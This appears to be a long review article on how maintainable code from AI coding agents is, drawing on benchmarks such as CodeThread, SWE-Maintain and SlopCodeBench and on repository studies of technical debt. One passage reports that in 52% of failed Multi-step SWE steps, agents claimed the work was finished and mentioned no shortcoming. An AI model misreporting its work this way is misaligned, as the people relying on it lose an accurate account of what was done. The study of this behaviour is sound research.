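| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | 71.7 → 66.7 | 62.6 → 61.6 | 65.7 → 62.6 | 74.7 → 68.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | 53.1 → 50.0 | 46.9 → 50.0 | 62.5 → 59.4 | 65.6 → 62.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 259 | 46.3 → 38.6 | 39.0 → 39.8 | 45.2 → 32.0 | 43.6 → 36.7 |
| FeatBench | 16 | 50.0 → 56.2 | 56.2 → 43.8 | 62.5 → 56.2 | 56.2 → 56.2 |

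The models did worse on their own code in 12 of the 16 comparisons. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5 did slightly better on its own code in two comparisons and Claude in one, and MiniMax did equally well in one. The two small benchmarks are weak evidence by themselves. On FeatBench, Claude's gain of 6.2 points comes from one task, and GPT-5's loss of 12.5 points comes from two. SWE-bench Pro is more informative. Three of the four models lost between about 7 and 13 points on it, while GPT-5 lost nothing.

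Averaged over the four models, the drop was 4.05 points for bug fixes, 6.25 for new features and 8.21 for refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. For tasks that combined a new feature with refactoring, it was 6.82 points. GLM 4.7 has a large effect on these averages because it lost more than 15 points on everything except bug fixes. Without it, the drop is about 4.1 points for bug fixes, 3.2 for new features and 5.7 for refactoring, so the results don't clearly show that agent code causes more trouble as the next change gets more ambitious.

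Patel and colleagues also looked at every case in which a model solved the issue in one version of the project and failed in the other. There were 454 of these cases, and the model succeeded on the human code in 292 of them (64.3%) and on the AI code in 162. Each model had only one attempt per version, and agents' results vary from run to run, so many of these differences must be due to luck. But luck alone should split the cases about equally between the two versions. Over the 2,500 or so pairs of attempts, the surplus of 130 means the success rate was roughly 5 percentage points higher on the human code.

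### What went wrong on the agents' code

To find out what distinguished the human code's wins from its losses, Patel and colleagues measured two kinds of code length, cyclomatic complexity, and a related score that penalises nested branches. None of these measures of the restored functions helped predict which version would win. Human code won more often when the agent's later change was longer in the agent's version than in the human one, but the extra length could as easily be a result of the difficulty as a cause.

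A language model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, also compared the agent's functions with the human ones and labelled differences in behaviour. Where the agent's version checked inputs or handled errors differently, the odds that human code would win were 1.83 times as high. For example, if human code would otherwise win 60% of the time, it would win about 73% of the time with such a difference.

An invented example shows how this kind of difference can get past the tests. Suppose the online shop has a function that looks up the percentage for a discount code, and nobody has written a test for an unknown code. A person wrote it like this:

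```python
def rate(code):
    return RATES[code]
```

An agent restores it like this:

```python
def rate(code):
    return RATES.get(code, 0)
```

Given an unknown discount code, the human version stops with an error, while the agent's version returns a discount of 0%. Later, the shop wants customers who mistype a code to see the message "This code does not exist". In the human version, a programmer can catch the error and show the message. The agent's version never raises an error, so the same addition does nothing, even though neither function is more tangled than the other.

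Two real cases from the experiment are similar. In a Go project, the human-written function stored the latest heartbeat, a regular signal that a program is still running, but the agent's version returned without storing it. The later change reported an empty date and failed its test. In a TypeScript project, the agent's version disabled an option on a web page, so clicking it no longer opened a dialog box. The agent later treated a new option the same way, and all nine tests of that change failed. In both cases, the agent's code was arguably wrong before anyone built on it.

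These differences explain only part of the gap. DeepSeek-V4 Pro examined 262 of the human code's 292 wins, excluding those where the agent's functions differed only in style. It traced the agent's failure to the labelled difference in 54 cases (20.6%) and classified it as unrelated in 74.4%. Many of the unexplained failures were presumably due to luck. If luck produced all 162 of the agent code's wins, it should have produced about as many for the human code, or more than half of its total. Some of the rest could come from structural problems that complexity scores don't capture.

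The comparison also favours human code in two ways. The later tests come from the project's own history, so they check for the behaviour that its programmers chose. In one case, a later test checked that a function rejected a call with two lists, which the human version did and the agent's version did not. The models' training data may also have included the human code and the fix that followed it.

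### Three changes in a row

Pan and colleagues' benchmark, SWE-Maintain, gives an agent three successive tasks in one project. It has 100 of these episodes from 50 Python projects, and each task is based on a real change from the project's history. The agent attempts the second and third tasks twice, once with the developers' earlier changes in the project and once with its own, including any mistakes. The tests stay hidden, so the agent never learns that an earlier change failed.

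The team checked that the developers' changes pass all the tests accumulated so far, apart from a few that a later change deliberately made obsolete. They ran five systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, producing 1,996 pairs of attempts.

Agents' success rate on the later tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they worked on their own code (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). The loss was 4.0 points on the second task and 7.2 on the third. On the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the own-code run did 1.8 points better, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the later loss.

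The gap widened to 14.0 points when success also required all earlier tests to pass. The table splits that result by the state of the agent's code before the new task began.

| The agent's earlier code | Pairs | Success on developers' code | Success on own code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 |
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 |
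| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 |
| Passes them, and the next task is not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 |

Part of the 14-point gap comes from the scoring, because an agent that starts from code with a hidden failure can succeed only if it happens to fix a fault it wasn't told about. But inherited failures also made new work harder. In the 1,349 cases where the agent's code already failed an earlier test, agents solved the new task itself 7.6 points less often than when they started from the developers' code.

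In one case, an agent working on `python_unidiff`, which reads descriptions of code changes, had to add a function that accepts text. The developers' version wrapped the text so the program could read it like a file. The agent split the text into lines, which removed the line endings, and its code failed the hidden tests. On the next task, the agent copied its faulty method into a second function and failed again. When it started that task from the developers' code instead, it copied their method and passed.

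In the 619 cases where the agent's code passed all earlier tests and had not already solved the next task, the disadvantage disappeared. Agents did 2.7 points better on their own code than on the developers' (interval −0.5 to +6.1). Pan and colleagues conclude that such code is as good a starting point for the next agent as the developers' own. This is slightly too strong, because on the new task alone, agents in the same cases did 1.1 points worse on their own code (interval −3.8 to +1.6), so a loss of two or three points is still possible.

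### Why the two experiments disagree

In CodeThread, human code did better in 64.3% of the cases where the two versions had different outcomes. In SWE-Maintain's 619 cases, human code did better in 36 and agent code in 53, so human code's share was only about 40%. Both experiments ran the agents only once per version, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference between their results.

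SWE-Maintain's tests were probably harder to pass than CodeThread's. They targeted the change the agent had just made, and reviewers had matched each one to a requirement in the instructions. The agent couldn't see them, so it couldn't keep adjusting its code until they passed. CodeThread's filter used tests of the project's existing behaviour. An agent could probably run most of these while it worked, and they may have checked little of what the emptied functions did. Code that behaved differently in ways the tests didn't check would therefore pass CodeThread's filter more easily. This explanation is a guess, because neither team measured how thoroughly the tests covered the agent's code.

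The projects in SWE-Maintain are also small. Half have at most 1,744 lines of Python, and the typical developer change touched 17 lines in one file. An agent can read nearly all of a program that size, so it hardly matters where a function is. In CodeThread's SWE-bench Pro tasks, the average fix changed about five files and eleven functions. Excluding the tiny FeatBench sample, three of the four models had their largest drops on those tasks. SWE-Maintain also leaves out pure refactoring, where CodeThread's average drop was largest.

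CodeThread deliberately makes the second task depend on the restored code. In SWE-Maintain, 55 of the 200 later tasks are unrelated to the earlier ones, which may have hidden some of the effect, since bad code can do little harm if nobody returns to it. But when an agent's earlier change had reached the functions that the next task needed, agents tended to do better on their own code and used fewer tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Although exploratory, this result is the opposite of what we would expect if agents left behind code that is hard to extend.

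The two experiments also have no models in common, so the published results can't separate the effect of the models from that of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash are newer than the four models in CodeThread, and newer models may write functions that are easier to build on. Neither team tested Claude Opus 5.5 or any of OpenAI's GPT-6 models.

### Untested behaviour or tangled structure

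Both experiments suggest that agents struggle more with behaviour that earlier tests missed than with complex code. In CodeThread, differences in input checks and error handling predicted failure, but complexity did not. In SWE-Maintain, the trouble was mostly with code that failed tests the agent couldn't see. An ordinary project might not have those tests, and the faults would then go unnoticed until somebody built on the code.

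If this reading is right, part of Marcus's complaint about maintainability is really about correctness, and better tests would help with it. But the boundary between the two is not always clear. When the agent in the shop example wrote its lookup function, nobody had decided what should happen to unknown codes, so neither version was wrong yet.

The evidence that structure doesn't matter is weaker. Complexity scores may not measure maintainability well, so poor structure could still cause trouble that the scores don't predict. Pan and colleagues also found no property of the agents' code that predicted a failure on the next task, but they had only 36 such failures to analyse. CodeThread fixes the name, inputs and location of every function in advance, so an agent has few opportunities to make a bad architectural decision.

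One of Pan and colleagues' cases looks structural. An agent had to make a scheduling program, `parse_crontab`, work with Python 3, which no longer has some of the names that the program used. The developers defined replacements once for the whole file, while the agent rewrote each place that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. Code that the project added later relied on the shared definitions, so 8 of the 10 tests for the third task failed in the agent's version, which lacked them. This resembles the shop's gift-card rule, which a programmer had to update in seven places. But the people who wrote the later code worked from the developers' version, and they would probably have used different names if they had worked from the agent's.

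A more direct test is to keep a program's behaviour the same and change only its structure. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, made a cleaner and a messier version of each of six code bases. For three of them, agents degraded clean code by duplicating logic, merging functions and adding unused code. For the other three, agents cleaned up code that was already messy. Each project's tests had to keep passing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted 33 tasks ten times in each version, for a total of 660 runs.

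The agent's work passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code, so cleaning up the code made no real difference to the pass rate. In one private code base, the messier version scored more than six times as high for complexity per line, but the pass rates differed by only 1.3 points. On average, the agent used 7% to 8% fewer tokens on the cleaner code and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited.

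Clean structure didn't always save tokens. In one case, the clean-up replaced two functions, each several hundred lines long, with short ones that called named helpers. The agent could search for the helper it needed, and it read 35% fewer tokens. In another case, the clean-up added helpers around the central code but left that code unchanged, and the agent read 8% more tokens.

Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells tools for finding messy code, so their finding that messy code didn't lower the pass rate goes against the company's commercial interest. But the model passed more than 90% of the tests, which left little room for improvement, and harder tasks might reveal a difference. The messier versions were also messy in ways that an automatic analyser can detect, and it may not detect code that is poorly divided into parts.

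Code structure seems to matter more in refactoring. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) scored code with CodeHealth, CodeScene's 1-to-10 measure, which lowers a file's score for each code smell. When refactoring, medium-sized models broke healthy code significantly less often than unhealthy code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same trend but broke code less often overall. In *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026), agents given guidance based on such scores attempted more substantial refactoring. On code with a score of 9, the guidance raised the share of effective refactorings by 26 to 34 percentage points. On code with a score of 5, it made almost no difference in C++, but it lowered the share by 8 points in Java and 25 in Python because the agents broke the programs more often.

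These refactoring results are hard to apply to Marcus's argument because unhealthy files may contain harder problems as well as worse code. But they suggest that Trivedi and Schmitt's reassuring result may not extend to badly degraded programs or to tasks that require changing a program's structure.

### When a person makes the next change

An agent can reread a confusing file for some extra tokens, while a person may lose an afternoon to it. People also still do most of the later work. In the projects examined in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026), human developers made 1,284 of the 1,543 later commits (83.21%) to files that AI had created. Some of the human commits may also contain AI-written code, so the agents' real share could be higher.

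The best experiment with human developers predates autonomous coding agents. In *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), developers added a search feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes. Those who used an AI assistant produced 39 solutions and those who did not produced 37, all of which passed the acceptance tests. Then 75 other developers each received one of these solutions at random and added another search feature without AI. Of the 151 people who completed the experiment, 95% were professional developers.

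The developers who extended AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, against 173 for those who extended unassisted code. This difference could easily be chance, since the interval ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The finished programs had nearly the same average CodeHealth score, 8.49 against 8.44, and in both groups the median program's tests ran 70% of its lines. In a second analysis, the code was slightly healthier, by 0.1 points, when the original author was a habitual AI user.

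The experiment was too small to settle the question. Borg and colleagues planned for at least 128 people in the second round and got 75. With 75, they had a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. About half of all participants also worked in several sittings, so many of the times are their own estimates. The results make a very large harm from AI assistance unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a moderate one.

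The AI-assisted code also came from people who were closely involved in writing it. They worked in late 2024, mostly with GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, and Borg and colleagues saw nobody hand the whole task to an autonomous agent. One participant with 30 years of experience described constantly pushing the AI towards better code and pointing out its poor suggestions. The software architect who commented under Marcus's post worked the same way, which is very different from vibe coding. The experiment therefore supports the view that a professional can use AI without making the code harder for colleagues to change, but it doesn't test what happens when nobody reads the code.

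Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with code from autonomous agents. Patel and colleagues considered having people build on agents' code, but decided against it because they would have had to recruit many developers.

In an experiment for *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), participants produced some code with a language model and some by themselves, then rated how well they understood each. On average they rated the generated code slightly lower, though about half reported no difference. In 33 interviews afterwards, however, all the participants agreed that they generally understand generated code less well than their own. Three were certain that no amount of effort would close the gap, especially for complex code.

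In a company, the person who makes the next change to code often made the last one, and the change is quicker partly because they remember why the code looks the way it does. Borg and colleagues could not have detected a loss of that memory when AI helps write the code, because the developers in their second round were all new to the code, whether or not AI had helped to write it.

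## What happens when agents keep extending their own code

Architecture comes last on Marcus's list, and a single change rarely tests it, because nearly any way of dividing a program into parts has room for one more feature. A poor division shows only after several changes, when new features no longer fit the existing parts and the programmer has to rework those parts.

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) therefore had agents build small programs from scratch and then extend them several times. "Slop" is slang for low-quality AI output produced in bulk.

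### A search tool in five steps

In one of the benchmark's problems, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. In the first step, the tool only has to search Python files for exact text or simple text patterns. The second step adds JavaScript and C++. The third adds searches by structure, so that one pattern can find every call to a function, whatever is inside the brackets. The fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java.

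An agent might start with a loop like this one, which is invented:

```python
for path in root.rglob("*.py"):
    search(path, rules)
```

Or it might write this:

```python
LANGUAGES = {".py": "python"}

for path in root.rglob("*"):
    language = LANGUAGES.get(path.suffix)
    if language:
        search(path, rules, language)
```

Both loops search the same files and pass the same tests. While Python is the only language, the shorter one is arguably better. Adding JavaScript requires a new entry in the longer loop's list. The shorter loop has no place to record a file's language, which the tool now needs because some rules apply only to certain languages.

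A two-line loop is easy to fix, but an agent may also have assumed Python in the search function, the rule checker and the output. Orlanski and colleagues point out that such a program needs reworking at the second step and again at the fifth. The agent could not have known at the start that it would need to support other languages, so the more telling decision is how it adds them later. It can reorganise the program around the idea of a language or add a branch for JavaScript wherever something breaks.

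### How the benchmark works

The May 2026 version of SlopCodeBench has 36 problems of three to eight steps each, 196 steps in total. The instructions describe only the program's external behavior, such as the commands it accepts and the output it prints. Unlike in CodeThread, the agent chooses its own files and functions.

The agent never sees the tests or learns whether it passed. Each step begins a new session, in which the agent receives the next instructions and its existing code, but not the earlier conversation, so it has to work out its own design from the code. Orlanski and colleagues ran 15 models, all writing Python, mostly in the model makers' own tools.

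They also measured the code's quality after every step, whether or not the program worked. Their main measure, erosion, shows how far a program's complexity has collected in a few complicated functions. Each function gets a "mass":

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of the functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Suppose a program has three functions. One has a complexity of 20 and is 100 lines long, so its mass is 20 × √100 = 200. The other two each have a complexity of 5 and 25 lines, so each has a mass of 5 × √25 = 25. Erosion is 200 ÷ 250 = 0.8. If the agent splits the big function into four, each with a complexity of 6 and 25 lines, no function is above the limit and erosion drops to 0. It drops to 0 whether the split makes the program much easier to change or cuts the function at arbitrary points.

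The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once.

### Scores and the effect of early mistakes

No agent passed every step of any problem. GPT-5.5 did best and passed 14.8% of the steps.

The scoring is harsh because each step repeats the tests from earlier steps. Suppose that at the second step the search tool misses files ending in `.mjs`, a JavaScript extension, but does everything else correctly. It fails that step and, unless the agent notices the mistake, the third, fourth and fifth as well, so it scores one out of five. Orlanski and colleagues therefore also report an isolated score, which counts only each step's new tests. On that score, the tool gets four out of five.

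GPT-5.5's isolated score was 28.1%, so inherited mistakes explain only a small part of its failures. The published percentages imply the following breakdown of its 196 steps:

| Outcome | Steps |
|---|---|
| Passed every test | 29 |
| Failed only tests from earlier steps | 26 |
| Passed the new tests of behaviour that the instructions state or show, but failed other new tests | 76 |
| Failed some of those basic tests too | 65 |

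The largest group did what the instructions plainly described but failed on unusual inputs or error handling. Agents have to infer some of these cases from the instructions, so a few tests may be as unfair as those OpenAI found in SWE-bench. A second author reviewed each problem, but nobody outside the team seems to have audited the tests.

Across all models, the share of steps that passed the basic tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, while the average cost of a step more than doubled. Bad code may have contributed, but the later steps may also be harder. Orlanski and colleagues didn't run the later steps on a clean version of the program, which would have separated the two effects.

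### How the code changed

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Verbosity grew almost entirely because duplication nearly doubled, while the wasteful patterns stayed about as common.

A resource-management tool called `forge` shows how this happens. At the first step, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a main function with 38 lines and a complexity of 13, which used a standard Python library to read the user's options. Seven steps later, the function had 240 lines and a complexity of 92, and its mass had grown from about 80 to about 1,425. The agent had dropped the library and was reading seven options by hand. Each option had two branches, one for input like `--role admin` and one for input like `--role=admin`. A single short helper could have handled all seven options. To change how the tool reads options, a programmer now has to edit every pair of branches.

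Human projects also deteriorate, so Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python repositories. These averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, compared with 0.68 and 0.44 for the agents' programs. Hobby projects scored about as well as famous ones. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human projects where they could measure the change.

The difference in level between agents' code and people's code is large, but no person wrote the benchmark's programs, so some of the difference may come from the kind of software rather than from who wrote it. The finding that agents' code erodes five times as fast is weaker, because it compares growth per benchmark step with growth between commits sampled from a project's history, and two neighbouring samples might be a day or a year apart.

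### Differences between models

Nine of the 15 models had an average erosion above 0.7, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were at about 0.5. By November 2026, newer models had been added to the public leaderboard, *SlopCode Bench*, from Snorkel AI, a data company that supports the benchmark with a grant.

| Model | Effort | Steps passed | Isolated score | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | high | 8.2% | 20.9% | 0.76 |
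| GPT-5.4 | high | 10.7% | 23.5% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | extra high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6 Astra | medium | 14.8% | 29.1% | 0.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 0.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 0.47 |

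The best score has risen by only three steps out of 196 since GPT-5.5, although models have improved much more on other programming benchmarks. Perhaps agents are still poor at working out unstated cases, or perhaps some tests require details that nobody could infer. Erosion hasn't improved steadily either. Anthropic's newest models wrote much less eroded code than Opus 4.7 when they reasoned at length, but at medium effort Opus 5.5's erosion score was back at 0.70. With the extra reasoning, Opus 5.5 wrote cleaner code but cost about four times as much and passed slightly fewer steps.

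These figures need some care because the leaderboard doesn't show which prompt each run used, and some older runs had prompts that asked for clean code. Its verbosity column is also hard to trust. GPT-6 Astra scores 0.158 at extra-high effort, which would be better than the human average, but the leaderboard also lists 82.6% of the model's lines as matching a wasteful pattern. The two figures can't both be right if verbosity counts every such line.

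### Asking for cleaner code

In the main runs, the prompt told the agent only to satisfy the instructions. Orlanski and colleagues also tried an "anti-slop" prompt with three OpenAI models, which listed things to avoid, including oversized functions, long if-else chains and variables used only once.

| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Steps passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | plain | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% |
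| | anti-slop | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | plain | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% |
| | anti-slop | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | plain | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% |
| | anti-slop | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% |

The paper's abstract gives the improvement as up to a third, which is roughly right for verbosity, but erosion fell by between 34% and 58%. With the prompt, GPT-5.5's programs were less eroded than the average human project and about as verbose. So erosion was high in the main runs partly because nobody had mentioned quality to the agents. But the prompt named several of the things the two measures count, so the agents may have improved less in other respects.

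The prompt gave agents a cleaner start but generally didn't stop the decline. Quality still worsened by an average of 1.3 percentage points per step, and only GPT-5.4 finished with cleaner code than it began with. A second prompt told the agent to plan first and tidy up at the end. It reduced erosion less, and all three models passed fewer steps with it. Each model seems to have had only one run per prompt, so GPT-5.5's fall from 14.8% to 9.2% could be partly luck. Asking for clean code had backfired in Kadam's single-request experiments, perhaps because short functions leave little to clean up.

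Repeated measurement works better than a request in the prompt. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026), agents received reports on which of their functions were too complex. On SlopCodeBench, they edited 87% to 94% of the flagged functions, and erosion never rose above 0.022. An ordinary project could do the same, because tools that calculate complexity are free and run in seconds.

### Longer sequences and real projects

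SlopCodeBench's programs are small and new, while most programmers work on large, old ones. In *Beyond Isolated Tasks*, Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called SWE-STEPS from 963 real pull requests from six popular Python projects, arranged into 168 sequences of 3 to 11 changes. In one setting, the agent makes each change separately, starting from the developers' own code. In another, it works through the whole sequence in one conversation and builds on its own earlier code.

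On a subset of 80 changes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 53 when given each one separately and 35 when given them in sequence, a drop of 22.5 percentage points. GPT-5.2 had the smallest drop, from 45 to 39. Shastry and colleagues conclude that benchmarks with isolated tasks overestimate agents' performance by up to about 20 percentage points, because they don't measure the effects of earlier bugs and inefficient code.

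Much of the drop seems to come from the agent getting confused by earlier parts of the conversation, which would happen even if all the earlier code were excellent. When Shastry and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro classify 45 of Sonnet's failures in sequence, 20 were cases where the agent worked on an earlier task instead of the current one. In the data library pandas, for example, the agent was supposed to fix a crash in a function that reads nested data. It mistook old test results from a previous task about grouping data for its current assignment and implemented that feature again. SlopCodeBench avoids this confusion by starting a new session at each step.

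Shastry and colleagues also used an automatic analyser to compare the agents' code with the developers' in three of the projects. The agents usually added more complexity and more estimated technical debt, meaning future work that a quick solution creates. In Haystack, a toolkit for building AI applications, Gemini 3 Pro completed all seven changes in sequence, but its estimated debt jumped near the end while the developers' stayed close to zero. The developers' code sometimes became simpler over a sequence, perhaps because they tidied up as they went. The comparison covers very few sequences, only two of them from Haystack.

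*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested newer models on much bigger jobs. Each of its 69 tasks has between 5 and 15 steps, and each step has a time limit of two to four hours. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for the programming language Lua and then upgrades it through four later versions of the language. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 56.8% of the steps, but it completed every step in only 18.5% of its attempts.

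That is more often than the share of steps passed would suggest. If each step had an independent 56.8% chance of passing, agents would complete a typical eight-step task about 1% of the time (0.568⁸). But successes and failures come in runs. Across all nine models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a pass and 14.1% of those that followed a failure. A broken program is surely harder to extend, but the gap also reflects hard tasks, weak models and the retesting of earlier behaviour in most steps. To separate these causes, Zeng and colleagues plan to start each step from a correct solution.

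In 52% of the failed steps, the agent reported that it had finished and mentioned no shortcoming. Agents rarely failed for lack of time. In a task about laying out web pages, Claude Fable 5.1 passed every public test but miscalculated the size of "floats", boxes that text flows around. The public tests included 2 cases with floats, while the hidden tests included 22. Agents that succeeded on the same steps had more often checked their work against something independent, such as another program that already did the job.

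Agents do better when somebody tells them what is wrong. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents new requirements in stages and, as a real user normally would, reported any failures to them. The best of 12 models completed 72.1% of the 61 tasks, though the scores aren't comparable with SlopCodeBench's because the tasks differ. Across all the models, two rounds of corrections repaired only 15.4% of the failed stages.

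### Whether erosion predicts later trouble

Erosion and verbosity describe the form of the code. They matter for Marcus's argument only if eroded code takes more work to change later, and SlopCodeBench's data give little sign that it does. Orlanski and colleagues correlated several measures of the code at one step with results at the next. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

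| Measure of the code | Correlation with passing the next step | Correlation with the next step's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |
| Duplicated code | −0.042 | 0.114 |
| Complexity of the most complex function | −0.117 | 0.356 |
| Lines of code | −0.212 | 0.502 |

Erosion was almost unrelated to success and only weakly related to cost. The number of lines predicted both better. Changing the complexity limit or the weight given to length made little difference. Patel and colleagues and Pan and colleagues had likewise found that such measures of agents' code generally did not predict trouble on the next task.

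*Metrics-in-the-Loop* comes closer to an experiment, because feedback pushed erosion nearly to zero. Agents showed no clear gain in tests passed, though they should have if erosion were holding them back. In one analysis on SlopCodeBench, the odds of success were 18% lower when agents received reports on both complexity and test coverage, which would reduce a 50% success rate to about 45%.

*Metrics-in-the-Loop* itself raises the objection that these programs are too small for structure to matter much. The correlations also extend only one step ahead, whereas the harm from a bad design may build up slowly. Trivedi and Schmitt found that agents used somewhat fewer tokens on cleaner code, but they leave open whether such savings would compound over years of changes.

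Orlanski is mainly worried about how erosion affects people. In Snorkel AI's interview *SlopCodeBench* (2026), he accepted that it is not entirely bad for the models, which make whatever change is easiest. But he argued that a person eventually has to fix something the agent can't. If one deeply nested function contains dozens of conditions, that person may find it easier to rewrite the program than to understand it. This is plausible, but neither SlopCodeBench nor the studies that build on it timed people working on these programs.

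He also described a case where duplication did immediate harm. In a problem about manufacturing in a video game, agents write a calculation at the first step and are told at the fifth to reuse it. They often wrote a new version instead and got it wrong.

Duplication and complex functions can also be reasonable choices. The popular AI library Transformers has a verbosity of 0.451, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps separate files for each family of models. Scikit-learn, whose maintainers reviewed patches for METR, has an erosion of 0.41, about twice that of the web framework Flask. Orlanski said in the interview that leaving code alone isn't necessarily technical debt if it works to the standard its users need.

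## How much technical debt AI code leaves in real projects

Benchmarks can only simulate code maintenance, but public repositories record years of it. Most of them use Git, which stores every commit with its date and author, and researchers have searched these records for technical debt. The newest data ends in May 2026, so it includes no code from OpenAI's GPT-6 series or Claude Opus 5.5.

### How researchers find AI-written code

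A line of code doesn't show who wrote it, so researchers rely on traces that AI tools leave in a project's records. Some agents submit changes from their own accounts. Claude Code can name Claude as co-author in a commit's description. Codex prepares a change in a branch, a separate copy of the code, and puts its own name at the start of the branch's name. Projects that use the AI code editor Cursor may also contain a `.cursorrules` settings file. This file shows that somebody tried Cursor but, unlike a signature in a commit, doesn't link the tool to a particular change.

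Many uses of AI leave no trace in the commit, such as when a programmer pastes in a function from ChatGPT. The "human" code in these studies therefore contains some AI code. Xia and Miller (2026) point out in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* that this may make AI and human code look more alike than they are.

Code with an agent's signature can also be human work. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, checked 325 merged pull requests that a widely used dataset attributes to agents. The agent had made all the substantial changes in 67% of them, while people had made some of those changes in 22% and all of them in 6%. The rest were unclear.

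None of these methods covers private code, which is mostly what executives such as Brockman and Pichai are talking about. A company may review changes more strictly than a volunteer project does, or it may press its engineers to merge faster.

People's choices about when to use AI also distort the comparisons. A fast-growing project is more likely to try new tools, and it might have built up problems even without them. Within a project, programmers decide which jobs to give an agent. If they keep the delicate ones for themselves, the agent's code may need fewer repairs simply because its jobs were easier.

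### Problems that AI commits add and remove

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, collected 302,579 commits with AI signatures from 6,299 fairly popular public repositories. The commits came from GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin, and changed code in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript.

For each commit, the researchers ran automatic analysers on the changed files as they were just before and after it. A problem counted against the commit only if it was new and on a line the commit had changed. If a file already had 12 problems and the commit added an unused variable, only the unused variable counted.

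| Type of problem | Number introduced | Share of all problems | Share of commits that introduced one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 432,748 | 89.3% | 8.5% |
| Correctness faults | 28,931 | 6.0% | 0.5% |
| Security faults | 22,687 | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| All | 484,366 | 100% | 9.1% |

About nine in ten AI commits introduced no problems that the analysers could detect, while the others introduced an average of 17.5 each. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 99 problems by hand and found that about 14% were false alarms.

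The problems vary widely in severity. The most common code smell was catching every possible error at once, which can hide real failures. Most of the correctness faults were names that the code used but never defined. In Intel's camera software librealsense, for example, Copilot replaced a number with the name `DEVICE_INIT_SLEEP_SEC` without defining it. A maintainer added the definition three weeks later. A single test that ran the line would have caught this mistake, so it is a poor example of Marcus's complaint. The code smells are better examples because most of them don't change what the program does today.

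AI commits also removed 439,817 code smells, about 7,000 more than they added, although some probably disappeared only because the commit deleted the code around them. Code smells are the measure closest to maintainability, and on that measure the commits left the projects very slightly tidier. But they added more correctness and security faults than they removed, including about 1.5 new security faults for each one fixed.

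Liu and colleagues then checked the latest version of each project and found that 22.7% of the problems were still there. Old problems were about as likely to remain as new ones, at 22.8% of those more than nine months old and 21.3% of those less than three months old. If projects were steadily cleaning up, fewer of the old ones should have remained. Perhaps projects remove most problems within weeks and rarely return to the rest, though the older and newer problems also came from different projects and models.

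The 22.7% figure could be too high or too low. The researchers counted a problem as gone if somebody had deleted or rewritten the whole file. They also searched every branch for AI commits, so some of the problems counted as gone may never have reached the main version. In the hand-checked sample, their method wrongly classified about 15% of problems as surviving or gone.

More importantly, Liu and colleagues left out a comparison with human code because unlabelled AI code would have made it unreliable. Their data therefore can't show whether 9.1% is a high rate. Sun and colleagues' comparison of SWE-bench patches showed that analysers find many problems in human code too.

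### Whether AI code needs more changes later

Another approach is to follow AI and human code in the same projects and compare how soon people have to change each. Much of the worry about short-lived AI code comes from GitClear, a company that sells tools for measuring programmers' work. As Rahman and colleagues describe its report, GitClear examined about 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023 and found that churn, the share of lines that programmers revise or undo within two weeks, rose as AI assistants spread. But the report did not separate AI lines from human ones, so something else may have caused the rise. GitClear also has a commercial interest in companies worrying about code quality.

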